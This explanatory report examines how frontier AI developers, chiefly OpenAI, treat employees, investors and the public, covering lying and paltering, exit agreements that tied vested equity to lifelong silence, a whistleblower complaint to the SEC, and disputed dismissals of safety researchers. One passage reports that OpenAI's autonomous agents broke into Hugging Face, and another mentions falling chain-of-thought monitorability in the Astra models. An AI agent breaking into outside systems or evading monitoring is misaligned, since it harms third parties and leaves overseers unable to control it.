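# Integrity and conduct of frontier AI developers toward employees, investors, partners and the public

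## Who relies on AI developers' honesty, and what does integrity require?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Only a few companies do this, most of them American or Chinese, and few outsiders can see what happens inside them. Staff, investors, business partners, users and governments therefore depend heavily on what the companies tell them. Whether they can trust that information became a public question in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. Altman returned five days later under a different board.

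### The companies

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. It now runs its business through a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It has about 4,500 staff, and Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Facebook's owner, Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI, more recently called SpaceXAI, also train their own models.

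Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which makes the Qwen models. Mistral, in France, is the leading European developer. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades all nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

### What each group gives and cannot check

Staff give AI developers their labour, and some have accepted less pay than they could get elsewhere. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, has described turning down offers of two to three times market value to join. A recruit can check the salary but not whether the company will still hold to its mission in five years. Such companies usually pay staff partly in equity, meaning shares or share-like units, which is vested once the employee has earned it under the pay contract. Shares in a private company have no open market, so staff who want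 cash often wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which they may sell to investors. They depend on their employer for the terms of that sale and for the right to take part in it.

Directors are legally responsible for a company that they see mostly through papers its managers prepare. Investors see even less. OpenAI was a private company when it closed a funding round in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, so its investors could not check what managers told them against regular public filings like those required of Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent.

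Business partners that bring contracts and computing power may have to trust what a developer says about its own progress. Microsoft's rights under its agreements with OpenAI depended partly on whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, and OpenAI might have made that declaration itself. Under an October 2025 deal, an independent panel of experts would verify it. The two companies dropped the AGI clause in April 2026.

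Few users have that bargaining power. Users hand over their data and act on the answers they get. The closest thing they have to an inspection report is the system card (also called a model card), which the developer itself writes and releases with a model to report its abilities, limits and safety tests.

Lawmakers and the public give AI developers political permission by holding back from stricter rules and by buying their products. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced military AI contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Much of what the public gets in return is voluntary commitments, which no law requires companies to make. The most detailed is usually the safety framework, a developer's published rules for testing its models for severe risks and responding to the results. In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and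 Mistral to publish a full framework.

In daily life, people get around this kind of ignorance by dealing with the same party repeatedly. The philosopher Onora O'Neill points out in *What makes a Good Auditor?* that this method fails with opaque institutions whose expertise is arcane, so people need indirect evidence of their honesty, reliability, competence and motivation. O'Neill also distinguishes trust, an attitude that people give or withhold, from trustworthiness, a quality of those they rely on. Polls conflate the two, but one cannot infer that a party is trustworthy from the fact that others trust it, since 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can be wrong. ChatGPT's site is the fifth most visited in the world, but its popularity is not evidence that OpenAI keeps its word.

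### Five duties

Ordinary talk about integrity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rests on two intuitions: that integrity is a relation one has to oneself, and that it has some tie to acting morally. For a company the first comes down to something outsiders can look up, namely whether its acts match its words. The second comes down to how it treats the people who rely on those words. Five duties cover the ground, and a company can breach any one of them while keeping the other four:

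1. not lying;
2. not misleading people by true statements;
3. candour toward those to whom the company owes it;
4. keeping promises, or openly revising them;
5. not punishing criticism.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the most widely accepted definition of a lie: a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it to be true. Under this definition, a company that believed its forecast or safety claim did not lie, even if the forecast failed or later research overturned the claim. A statement can be a lie even if nobody believes it. A lie can also be told to a general audience, in a published report or an advertisement, so the definition can apply to system cards.

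But a company is many people, and the person who drafts a statement often does not know the facts. In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, Saul (2021) defines a negligent falsehood as a false claim by someone who did not take sufficient care to find out whether it was true. How much care is sufficient depends on the speaker's position. A public health official who announces falling infection rates from hearsay is negligent, while a bartender who repeats the same rumour to a friend perhaps is not. A frontier developer's press office is clearly in a position like the official's.

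Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and Mary replies that he has been ill for a fortnight. That is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers disagree about how bad this is compared with lying, and Webber (2023) sets out the positions. Jennifer Saul sees no general moral difference, since the intention and outcome can be the same. Clea Rees thinks misleading is generally worse, because it exploits the hearer's trust in what a speaker implies as well as in what the speaker asserts. Webber holds that people should generally treat lying as worse.

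People who are misled draw less of a distinction between lying and paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) reports two pilot studies and six experiments set in negotiations. People who paltered thought it more ethical than lying because they had told the truth. Once their targets discovered the deception, they judged it much as they judged a lie, and more harshly when the palter had answered a direct question.

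Harvard concluded that Francesca Gino, one of that paper's five co-authors, had committed research misconduct in other work, which Gino denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Paper #49*, a public record of who collected which data, three of the other four co-authors state that Gino collected data only for the second pilot study, not for any of the six main experiments. The fourth does not know.

Candour means volunteering what the other party needs to know, which U.S. securities law does not always require. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), a company whose subsidiary stored high-sulphur fuel oil had not discussed in its offering documents a coming international cap on sulphur in shipping fuel. It later announced a drop in storage contracts, its share price fell 41%, and an investor sued under the main U.S. anti-fraud rule for securities. The Supreme Court held unanimously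 that the rule covers half-truths, which "state the truth only so far as it goes", but not pure omissions, where a speaker says nothing and the circumstances give the silence no special meaning. Regulators may still act on an omission where another rule requires disclosure.

Some philosophers similarly distinguish keeping someone ignorant from causing a false belief, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on lying. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, goes further and argues that deception is the real threat to trust and that secrecy often is not. Families and doctors, for example, keep secrets without betraying anyone. Forced openness can even make people less honest, since they may massage what they write if they know it will become public.

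A developer need not tell everyone everything, and it may keep trade secrets and security details to itself. It owes candour where a law requires disclosure, where a director needs a fact in order to supervise, or where its own earlier statement has become misleading. It also owes candour when it has offered its own reliability as a reason for others to act, which may be the most common case for AI companies. Clark (2024), in a thesis on what trustworthiness people want from business, grounds an obligation in that offer. A company makes such an offer when it recruits staff or argues against regulation by claiming to be more careful than its rivals.

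Promises differ from statements of fact because a company can make a promise sincerely and later break it without having lied. Circumstances change, and keeping a commitment can sometimes do harm. To revise a promise openly, a company has to tell the people who relied on it what it is dropping and why before the change affects them, which a quiet edit to a web page does not do.

A company can breach the duty not to punish criticism without making any public statement, unlike the other four duties. It may impose a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids a person to criticise the company, even truthfully. It may also retaliate, that is, punish someone for raising a concern, for example by dismissing or demoting them. The usual target is a whistleblower, an insider who tells colleagues or outsiders about suspected wrongdoing or danger. The duty matters to everyone else because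 insiders are often the only people who can check whether the company has kept the other four.

### An invented case

Suppose a company announces, "We tested the model for months." In fact, it tested an early version for four months, retrained it, and tested the released version for six days.

If the executive who approved the sentence knew this and meant readers to believe the released version had been tested for months, the sentence is a palter. "The model" can refer to the whole line of versions, which makes the claim true, but most readers will take it to mean the product in front of them. The Supreme Court's term for such a statement is a half-truth. If no version had been tested for more than six days and the executive knew it, the same sentence would be a lie. If a press officer copied it from an old test plan without asking the testers, the fault is negligence. If the sentence answered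 a customer who had asked specifically about the released version, the findings of Rogers and colleagues suggest that the customer will resent it more.

If the company's system card and announcements instead don't mention testing time, this alone is a pure omission, and readers know the information is missing. But if the company's safety framework promised eight weeks of tests on every version it releases, readers of the framework will take silence to mean that the eight weeks happened. The company has then broken a promise, and it owes those readers the fact that testing took only six days. It could have met this duty by announcing before release that it was cutting testing from eight weeks to six days and explaining why. If a tester objects that six days is too few and loses a bonus over it, the company has retaliated, even if its announcements were accurate.

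### Manipulation

Manipulation only partly overlaps with these duties. Manipulating someone means steering their decision through trickery, or through pressure that falls short of coercion, rather than through honest reasons.

The "or" in that definition is a choice that philosophers contest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories into three rough families. The first treats manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, often because it is hidden. This fits framing tricks but not nagging or guilt trips, which the target almost always notices. The second treats it as trickery, extending the idea of deception from false beliefs to other faulty states, such as unwarranted fear or guilt. It also doesn't explain open nagging well. The third treats manipulation as pressure that falls between persuasion and coercion. It explains nagging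 well but not pure misdirection, which applies no pressure.

An account that includes both trickery and pressure covers the examples best, though nobody has fully explained what makes the two a single thing. This matters little for judging companies, because each can be identified separately, trickery by differences between what a company knows internally and what it says publicly, and pressure by deadlines, penalties and threats.

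Much influence appeals to something other than reason without being manipulative, as when people dress up for interviews or companies put on launch events. Manipulation also differs from coercion, which Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, whom the entry cites, place at the point where the incentives are so strong that one could not reasonably expect any rational person to refuse. A demand that puts an employee's vested equity at stake may fall on either side of that line, depending on the sum and on what the employee must give up to keep it.

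### Safety and good judgement are separate questions

The company in the invented case could have published an honest sentence: "We tested an early version for four months and this one for six days." The release might still have been reckless, or it might have been sound if the retraining changed little, but the disclosure would have let outsiders ask which. A developer can also test for eight weeks, fix the problems it finds, and then give evasive answers about what they were. Even for individuals, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity* allows that a person of integrity may act immorally.

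Safety grades therefore cannot replace a judgement about honesty. The Future of Life Institute gave Mistral the lowest score of nine developers, and its report criticises the company's leaders for playing down the risks of frontier AI. If the leaders believe what they say and have taken care to find out whether it is true, they have shown poor judgement, not dishonesty. Likewise, a developer that has published no safety framework has given the public less to rely on, but it has not broken a promise made in one.

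Competence should also be judged separately from honesty. O'Neill writes that people who honestly take on tasks beyond their ability are irritating but are not deceivers. Investors can lose as much money to an incompetent manager as to a dishonest one, but only dishonesty gives them reason to disbelieve the manager's next statement.

### How strong is the evidence?

Charges against AI companies arrive in forms of very different weight. The table runs from the strongest to the weakest.

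| Grade | What it is | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Court or regulator's finding | A judge, jury or agency has weighed the evidence and ruled | It answers only the legal question before it |
| Company admission | The company itself concedes the fact | It may concede the smaller fault |
| Contemporaneous document | An email, contract or minute from the time of the event | Whoever released it may have chosen it with care |
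| Sworn testimony | A witness speaks under penalty of perjury | Memory fades, and witnesses have interests |
| Named allegation | Someone makes the charge publicly under their own name | The speaker may have a grievance or a competing business |
| Anonymous allegation | A reporter knows the source and readers do not | Readers cannot question the source, or tell one source from several |

Documents rank above testimony because people usually write them before they know that a dispute will follow. A lawsuit, even a government's, remains a named allegation until a court rules on it or the company admits the facts. A ruling may also settle only a narrow question. In May 2026, Musk lost a suit against OpenAI and Altman because the jury found that Musk had filed it after the three-year limit. That finding is evidence of the highest grade about timing, but it doesn't establish whether OpenAI kept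 the promises in dispute.

Repetition alone adds little to a claim's credibility. O'Neill remarks that reading extra copies of a newspaper does not make a story more credible. Similarly, ten articles that trace back to one unnamed former employee amount to one anonymous allegation. A person who fears retaliation has good reason to ask for anonymity, so anonymity is not a sign of bad faith.

The company's denial belongs beside the charge, whatever the charge's grade, and deserves the same scrutiny. Readers learn more from a specific denial by a named official than from a general statement of values, but if the official knows the denial is false, it is itself a lie.

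A short public record of a developer's conduct is harder to interpret than a long one. O'Neill observes that untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness, because claims that people can easily see through fail. OpenAI has the longest public record of any frontier developer, partly because so much has come out through litigation and departing staff. For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute sent the developers a survey on matters such as whistleblower protection and outside testing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai responded, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. For those four, having few documented breaches is weak evidence of good conduct.

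## What must departing employees sign?

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had to choose between the freedom to criticise the company and pay they had already earned. The contracts that imposed this choice are now public, and OpenAI has admitted most of what they contain. The remaining dispute is over which executives knew about the terms.

### How OpenAI's exit agreements worked

OpenAI paid staff partly in units of a holding company. Under that company's founding documents, a departing employee had 60 days to sign a general release or lose the units, including vested ones. Employers routinely ask for a release, which is ordinarily a promise not to sue, so a recruit who noticed the condition had little reason to worry.

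Kelsey Piper, the reporter who obtained the papers for Vox, found that the agreement OpenAI gave to resigning employees banned signers from criticising the company for life. They could not even reveal that the agreement existed. In exchange, OpenAI offered only the equity they had already earned.

In two cases Piper reviewed, departing employees had seven days to sign the papers, not 60. One person asked for another week to get legal advice, and OpenAI refused. A second person wanted two more weeks, and a company representative told them that refusing to sign "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

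After one former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped writing to him about cancellation and instead told him that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. OpenAI's founding documents gave it sole discretion over who could sell in a tender and let it reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero.

A court might not have upheld all of these terms. A commenter on the forum post *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees* argues that contract law generally does not let one side impose new terms without giving something in return, and that staff had agreed in advance only to a general release. The commenter had not seen the contracts or researched California law. An employee with seven days to decide could hardly have tested this argument in court.

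### What a refusal could cost

Suppose an engineer leaves OpenAI in March 2024 with vested units worth $2 million at the latest tender price. If she signs the exit agreement, she keeps the units and can sell them at the next tender, but she can never publicly criticize OpenAI. If she refuses and OpenAI cancels the units, she loses the $2 million. If she refuses and OpenAI only bars her from tenders, she keeps the units but cannot sell them, perhaps until OpenAI goes public.

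Chances to sell were rare even for people in good standing. OpenAI had held three tender rounds by June 2024, according to Newsio's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024), and former staff typically sold months after current staff. The amount at stake also grew as people waited, because OpenAI's valuation rose from about $80 billion in spring 2024 to $852 billion in March 2026. Units worth $2 million at the start of that period would have been worth about $21 million at the end if they had kept pace with the valuation, less the effect of newly issued shares.

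OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and Piper's reports contain no case in which it did. But Maya could not have known that, because the people best placed to tell her had promised not to mention the agreement. Most people in her position signed. Even if she put the chance of cancellation at only one in ten, refusing would mean an expected loss of $200,000 in exchange for a freedom to criticise that she might never use.

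Outsiders also lost information, because they could not tell whether a silent former employee had no complaints or had sold the right to voice them.

### How the terms became public

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, quit in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign the exit agreement. The equity he expected to lose made up 85% of his family's net worth, according to *OpenAI Exodus*, an essay by Zvi Mowshowitz. Confidentiality agreements from his time as an employee still bound him, but he had not promised to keep the exit agreement secret.

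Piper's first report appeared on 17 May 2024. Altman responded the next day in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and never would, and that the exit papers should not have contained a provision for it. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Piper published the documents on 22 May.

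OpenAI then told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. By that account, Kokotajlo kept his equity. The company also said it was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only now. Its public statement made one exception, for mutual non-disparagement agreements.

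The memo did not mention tender offers. A spokesperson told Piper that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they worked. Fortune (2024) reported that earlier offers had penalised former employees who joined competitors. The two accounts seem to conflict, unless the penalty did not involve the price. In June 2024 OpenAI told staff that current and former employees would take part equally in future offers, and it applied looser rules to the tender at the end of that year.

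### Who knew?

The evidence against Altman's account is his signature on the holding company's founding papers, which contain the cancellation clauses. They are dated 10 April 2023 and carry three signatures, all Altman's. Other executives signed related papers. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had caught it about a month earlier, and that the delay was "on me". Piper reported that Kwon had signed a separation letter telling an employee to sign the release in order to keep vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed an exit agreement with the restrictive terms as late as 29 April 2024, around the time Kwon said his team had caught the problem.

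These documents date from the time of the events, which makes them strong evidence, but a signature does not prove that the signer read them. Chief executives sign many pages that lawyers prepare. Altman may also have meant that he did not know what departing staff were being told, which is a narrower claim than not knowing what the founding papers allowed. But a power to take back earned pay is so unusual in the industry that one would expect a lawyer to point it out to the person signing. When Piper asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the papers without Altman's knowledge, Kwon replied with an apology for the distress caused but did not answer the question.

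Altman lied if he knew, but if he signed without reading, his statement was true and he was negligent, which he came close to admitting when he wrote "i should have". The signatures make his account less likely, but they don't rule it out.

The same post also said "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop." This was accurate in that OpenAI had not cancelled any, but it did not address the company's threat to stop a former employee from selling, so it would have misled a reader who did not know about the threat. Piper could not establish who authorised it.

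In April 2025 twelve former employees asked to submit a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, arguing that the company had abandoned its nonprofit roots. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, reported that one of them, the researcher Todor Markov, added a three-page declaration. Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said he had directly lied to employees about how much he knew about the exit agreements and how involved he was in them. Markov inferred from this that Altman was probably also lying about other things, including OpenAI's commitment to its charter, the published principles that had drawn many idealistic people to the company.

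Markov now works at Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason for caution. But he told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot if Musk won, which gave him a reason to favor OpenAI. A bigger problem is that his charge is about what another person was thinking, so it depends on the same kind of inference as the one drawn from the signature page.

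OpenAI did not comment directly on what Markov said about Altman. It replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Altman defended his honesty in general terms when he testified in the case in May 2026. The verdict was based on the filing deadline, so it does not resolve any questions about the exit agreements.

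### The complaint to the securities regulator

One or more anonymous whistleblowers took the contracts to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which bars companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to it. Their law firm described the complaint in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). It listed four faults in OpenAI's agreements:

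- the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC;
- staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities;
- staff had to keep the agreements themselves confidential;
- staff had to give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

The terms that matter most to the public are those that make employees ask the company before reporting it and waive any reward for doing so. Employees who have to ask will probably not report, and those who have waived the reward have less reason to take the risk. The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every contract, fine OpenAI for each improper one and make the company tell past and current staff about their rights. The lawyers are advocates for their clients, but they gave the SEC the agreements as exhibits, so the charge rests on documents rather than an anonymous person's word.

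Staff of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, asked OpenAI for its employment agreements in July. A spokesperson said at the start of August that the company had not yet handed them over, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Grassley (2024) asked Altman for the revised agreements, every request employees had made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and a list of any SEC investigations. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected the right to go to any government agency and that it had voided non-disparagement provisions "for all current and former employees" in May. That was broader than its statement in May, which had left two-way agreements in force. Altman added that the company had voided its right to cancel vested equity, "although it was never used". This is the clearest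 admission that the right had existed. Grassley later cited such agreements in support of a bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

The SEC has announced no action against OpenAI over the agreements. Its decisions in other cases suggest that fixing the contracts would not by itself have protected the company. In 2015 the SEC sanctioned the engineering firm KBR even though KBR had agreed to correct its wording and contact former staff. Penalties vary widely. J.P. Morgan agreed to pay $18 million in January 2024, while the retailer Foot Locker agreed to pay $148,000 over agreements that 148 former staff had signed, or $1,000 each. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) describes the Foot Locker penalty as a significant decrease from many earlier ones. A fine at that rate would be very small for a company of OpenAI's size.

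### Anthropic, Meta and the others

Anthropic used non-disparagement clauses too. In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka alleged on the online forum LessWrong, which he runs, that the company had asked staff to sign secret ones. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in July that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June. He also said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this.

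According to McCandlish, Anthropic never tied these clauses to vested equity. That is a large difference, because a person who turns down severance still keeps everything they have earned. But Anthropic's remedy was narrower than OpenAI's in one respect. Anthropic promised not to enforce old clauses against people who wanted to raise safety concerns, which leaves open whether it would enforce them against someone with a complaint about pay or management.

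Meta has enforced a non-disparagement clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, who agreed to it when leaving in 2017. In March 2025, Wynn-Williams published *Careless People*, a memoir highly critical of the company's leaders. Meta went to an arbitrator, who within days ordered Wynn-Williams to stop promoting the book. The arbitrator did not rule on whether its contents were true. Meta says they are false and defamatory.

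Each breach could cost $50,000, so forty breaches could cost as much as Maya's whole holding. British MP Louise Haigh told the House of Commons in September 2025 that Wynn-Williams was close to bankruptcy. Meta replied that Wynn-Williams had entered the agreement voluntarily and had not had to pay anything so far.

No non-disparagement terms are publicly known at Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral or the Chinese developers. This is weak evidence that they have none. OpenAI's clause stayed hidden for about five years because it barred people from revealing that it existed, and a similar clause elsewhere could stay hidden for the same reason. Any of these companies could show whether it uses such terms by publishing its standard exit agreement.

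### Trade secrets and criticism

AI developers have good reasons to keep some things confidential. A training method can be very expensive to discover but cheap to copy, and a description of a model's security can help someone steal the model. Staff who move to a rival take this knowledge with them, and some may also try to steal secrets. Federal prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room to capture confidential talks about the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*.

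A company can protect confidential information without banning criticism. A confidentiality clause restricts the disclosure of certain information, while a non-disparagement clause restricts criticism even when it reveals nothing confidential. Neither "OpenAI took safety testing seriously" nor "OpenAI rushed its safety testing" would help a competitor much, but under OpenAI's old agreement a former employee could publish only the first.

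The better argument for non-disparagement clauses is that they prevent public disputes. A company may be unable to answer a bitter former employee without revealing private personnel matters, and a two-way clause also protects the employee's reputation with future employers. This argument holds when both sides agree freely, the company offers new money, and the employee has time to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's terms met none of these conditions. The argument is also weaker for frontier developers, because few people other than insiders can check their safety claims.

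Former staff can still be barred from explaining their criticism after a company drops its ban on criticism. When Kokotajlo and other current and former employees published an open letter in June 2024 asking for a right to warn the public about risks, some readers found their specific charges thin. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that agreements the employees had signed as a condition of working at the company might still bar them from saying more. A former employee may be free to say that a model was unsafe but not to describe the test that showed it.

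## What happens to employees who raise concerns?

Unlike former employees, current staff risk their jobs when they criticise their company. Three safety researchers at OpenAI say they lost their jobs in autumn 2026 because they put safety first. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information.

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, worked on chain-of-thought monitorability, which is whether people can check on an AI model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Korbak had helped investigate why monitorability had dropped in OpenAI's Astra models. The third, Jasmine Wang, co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

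In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two outside research groups examine its internal records of the attack: Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published its report in late August. On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access to the company, much like an employee's.

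Less than three weeks later OpenAI dismissed all three researchers. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

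OpenAI has not published its specific charges, so the public knows them only from the people accused. Korbak wrote that OpenAI objected to the way he had communicated with METR but did not tell him which messages it meant and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, adds that OpenAI had been writing its policies for the investigation as it went along, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood.

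Balesni was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, which required talking to outsiders. He says OpenAI told him in his exit call that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies sharing any. According to the letter, he coordinated with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

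Wang wrote that OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email inbox as the reason for her dismissal. The company had granted this access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. The executive's messages appeared among her own, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes, according to the letter.

The three addressed the letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and posted it on 8 October. They denied leaking material for an article in The Information about the Astra model, which they said had undermined their own work. They had also heard of allegations about a board-level memo, which OpenAI had never raised with them. They asked the company to keep Altman's promise to outside evaluators, avoid developments that would make models harder to monitor, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

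OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). The company added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI also gave reporters an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

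OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, which it did not link to METR. But NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the mishandling "went beyond" the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group. That wording suggests that this work was part of the complaint.

The two accounts conflict most directly over OpenAI's policies. The company calls them clear, while the researchers say it was still writing some of them. Dated copies would do much to settle this. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

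The evidence about the effect on colleagues is second-hand. The three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". The three have an interest in saying so and no longer work at OpenAI. But frightened employees are unlikely to give their names to a newspaper. Even a justified dismissal can frighten people who don't know which rule their colleague broke. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing its rules for outside contact, without revealing anything about the three.

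### Retaliation or ordinary discipline?

Safety researchers raise concerns as part of their job, so almost any dismissal of one will come soon after a concern. Timing is therefore weak evidence of retaliation, and other evidence is more useful.

| Evidence | Points to discipline | Points to retaliation | OpenAI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | Written and known before the act | New, vague or reread afterwards | Disputed |
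| Similar acts by others | Same penalty | Lighter penalty or none | Not public |
| The stated reason | Specific and in writing | Vague or shifting | General in public; oral, by Korbak's account |
| Chance to reply | Before the decision | Afterwards or never | Not on the board memo, the three say |
| Who decided | Someone the concern did not touch | Someone it embarrassed | Not public |
| An earlier concern | None, or unknown to the decider | Known and unwelcome | Safety work that might slow OpenAI, but no single complaint |

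An outsider would probably learn the most from how the company treats other employees. Suppose an audit finds that 40 people can still open a colleague's mailbox, and ten of them have opened a sensitive message. The company is strict if it dismisses all ten, but if it dismisses only the one who has been arguing for slower releases and just removes the other nine's access, the email looks like a pretext for the dismissal.

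The last row of the table shows a weakness in the researchers' case. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had dismissed them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", but the letter does not identify a specific warning that angered an executive. It describes them doing safety work that involved outsiders. If OpenAI dismissed them for doing that work in an approved way, it treated them badly and damaged its own safety effort, but the dismissals would be retaliation in the strict sense only if OpenAI meant to punish them for raising a concern.

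Both sides may also be partly right, because a company that wants to get rid of a troublesome employee can search for a real violation and find one. The question is then whether it would have dismissed a less troublesome employee for the same violation.

So far, the charge and the denial both rely on statements from interested parties, but much of the evidence should exist. Wang's requests to the IT department and her message to the executive would have left records, as would Balesni's exchanges with his managers. METR has its side of the correspondence with Korbak. OpenAI may have good privacy and security reasons not to publish such material, but an outside lawyer could read it and report a conclusion.

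### Earlier dismissals

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and his colleague Pavel Izmailov over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Zvi Mowshowitz cautioned in *OpenAI #8* that the detailed account comes from Aschenbrenner himself.

Leopold Aschenbrenner described his dismissal from OpenAI on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024. He said he had written a memo arguing that the company was poorly protected against theft by foreign states, and had shown it to colleagues. Some weeks later, a serious security incident prompted him to share it with board members, and human resources gave him a warning. He was later accused of leaking a separate document about preparing for advanced AI, which he said he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after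 removing what he considered sensitive. He said OpenAI told him that the security memo was why he was dismissed rather than just warned.

If OpenAI said that, it came close to admitting retaliation, because it would have punished him more harshly for raising a concern. But OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security. No court has ruled on the matter.

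The resemblance to the 2026 case is striking, but it has two possible explanations. OpenAI may use information rules against safety staff who become inconvenient. Or it may enforce those rules strictly against everyone, in which case safety staff will break them more often than others because they talk to more outsiders. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how OpenAI treats engineers who share similar material with, for example, a friend at another company.

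OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, an executive responsible for product policy, in January 2026, citing sexual discrimination. Beiermeister had opposed a planned feature that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. Beiermeister told the Wall Street Journal that the allegation was "absolutely false", and OpenAI said the departure had nothing to do with any issue Beiermeister had raised. Neither has published evidence. Outsiders can confirm that the objection came before the dismissal, but not that it caused the dismissal.

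Google has a longer history of such disputes. It parted with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, in December 2020 after a conflict over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned, but Gebru said she was fired. Two months later Google dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, who had been gathering material about Gebru's treatment. Here too, an employer accused of silencing staff alleged that an employee had mishandled documents. Google said Mitchell had moved confidential files out of the company.

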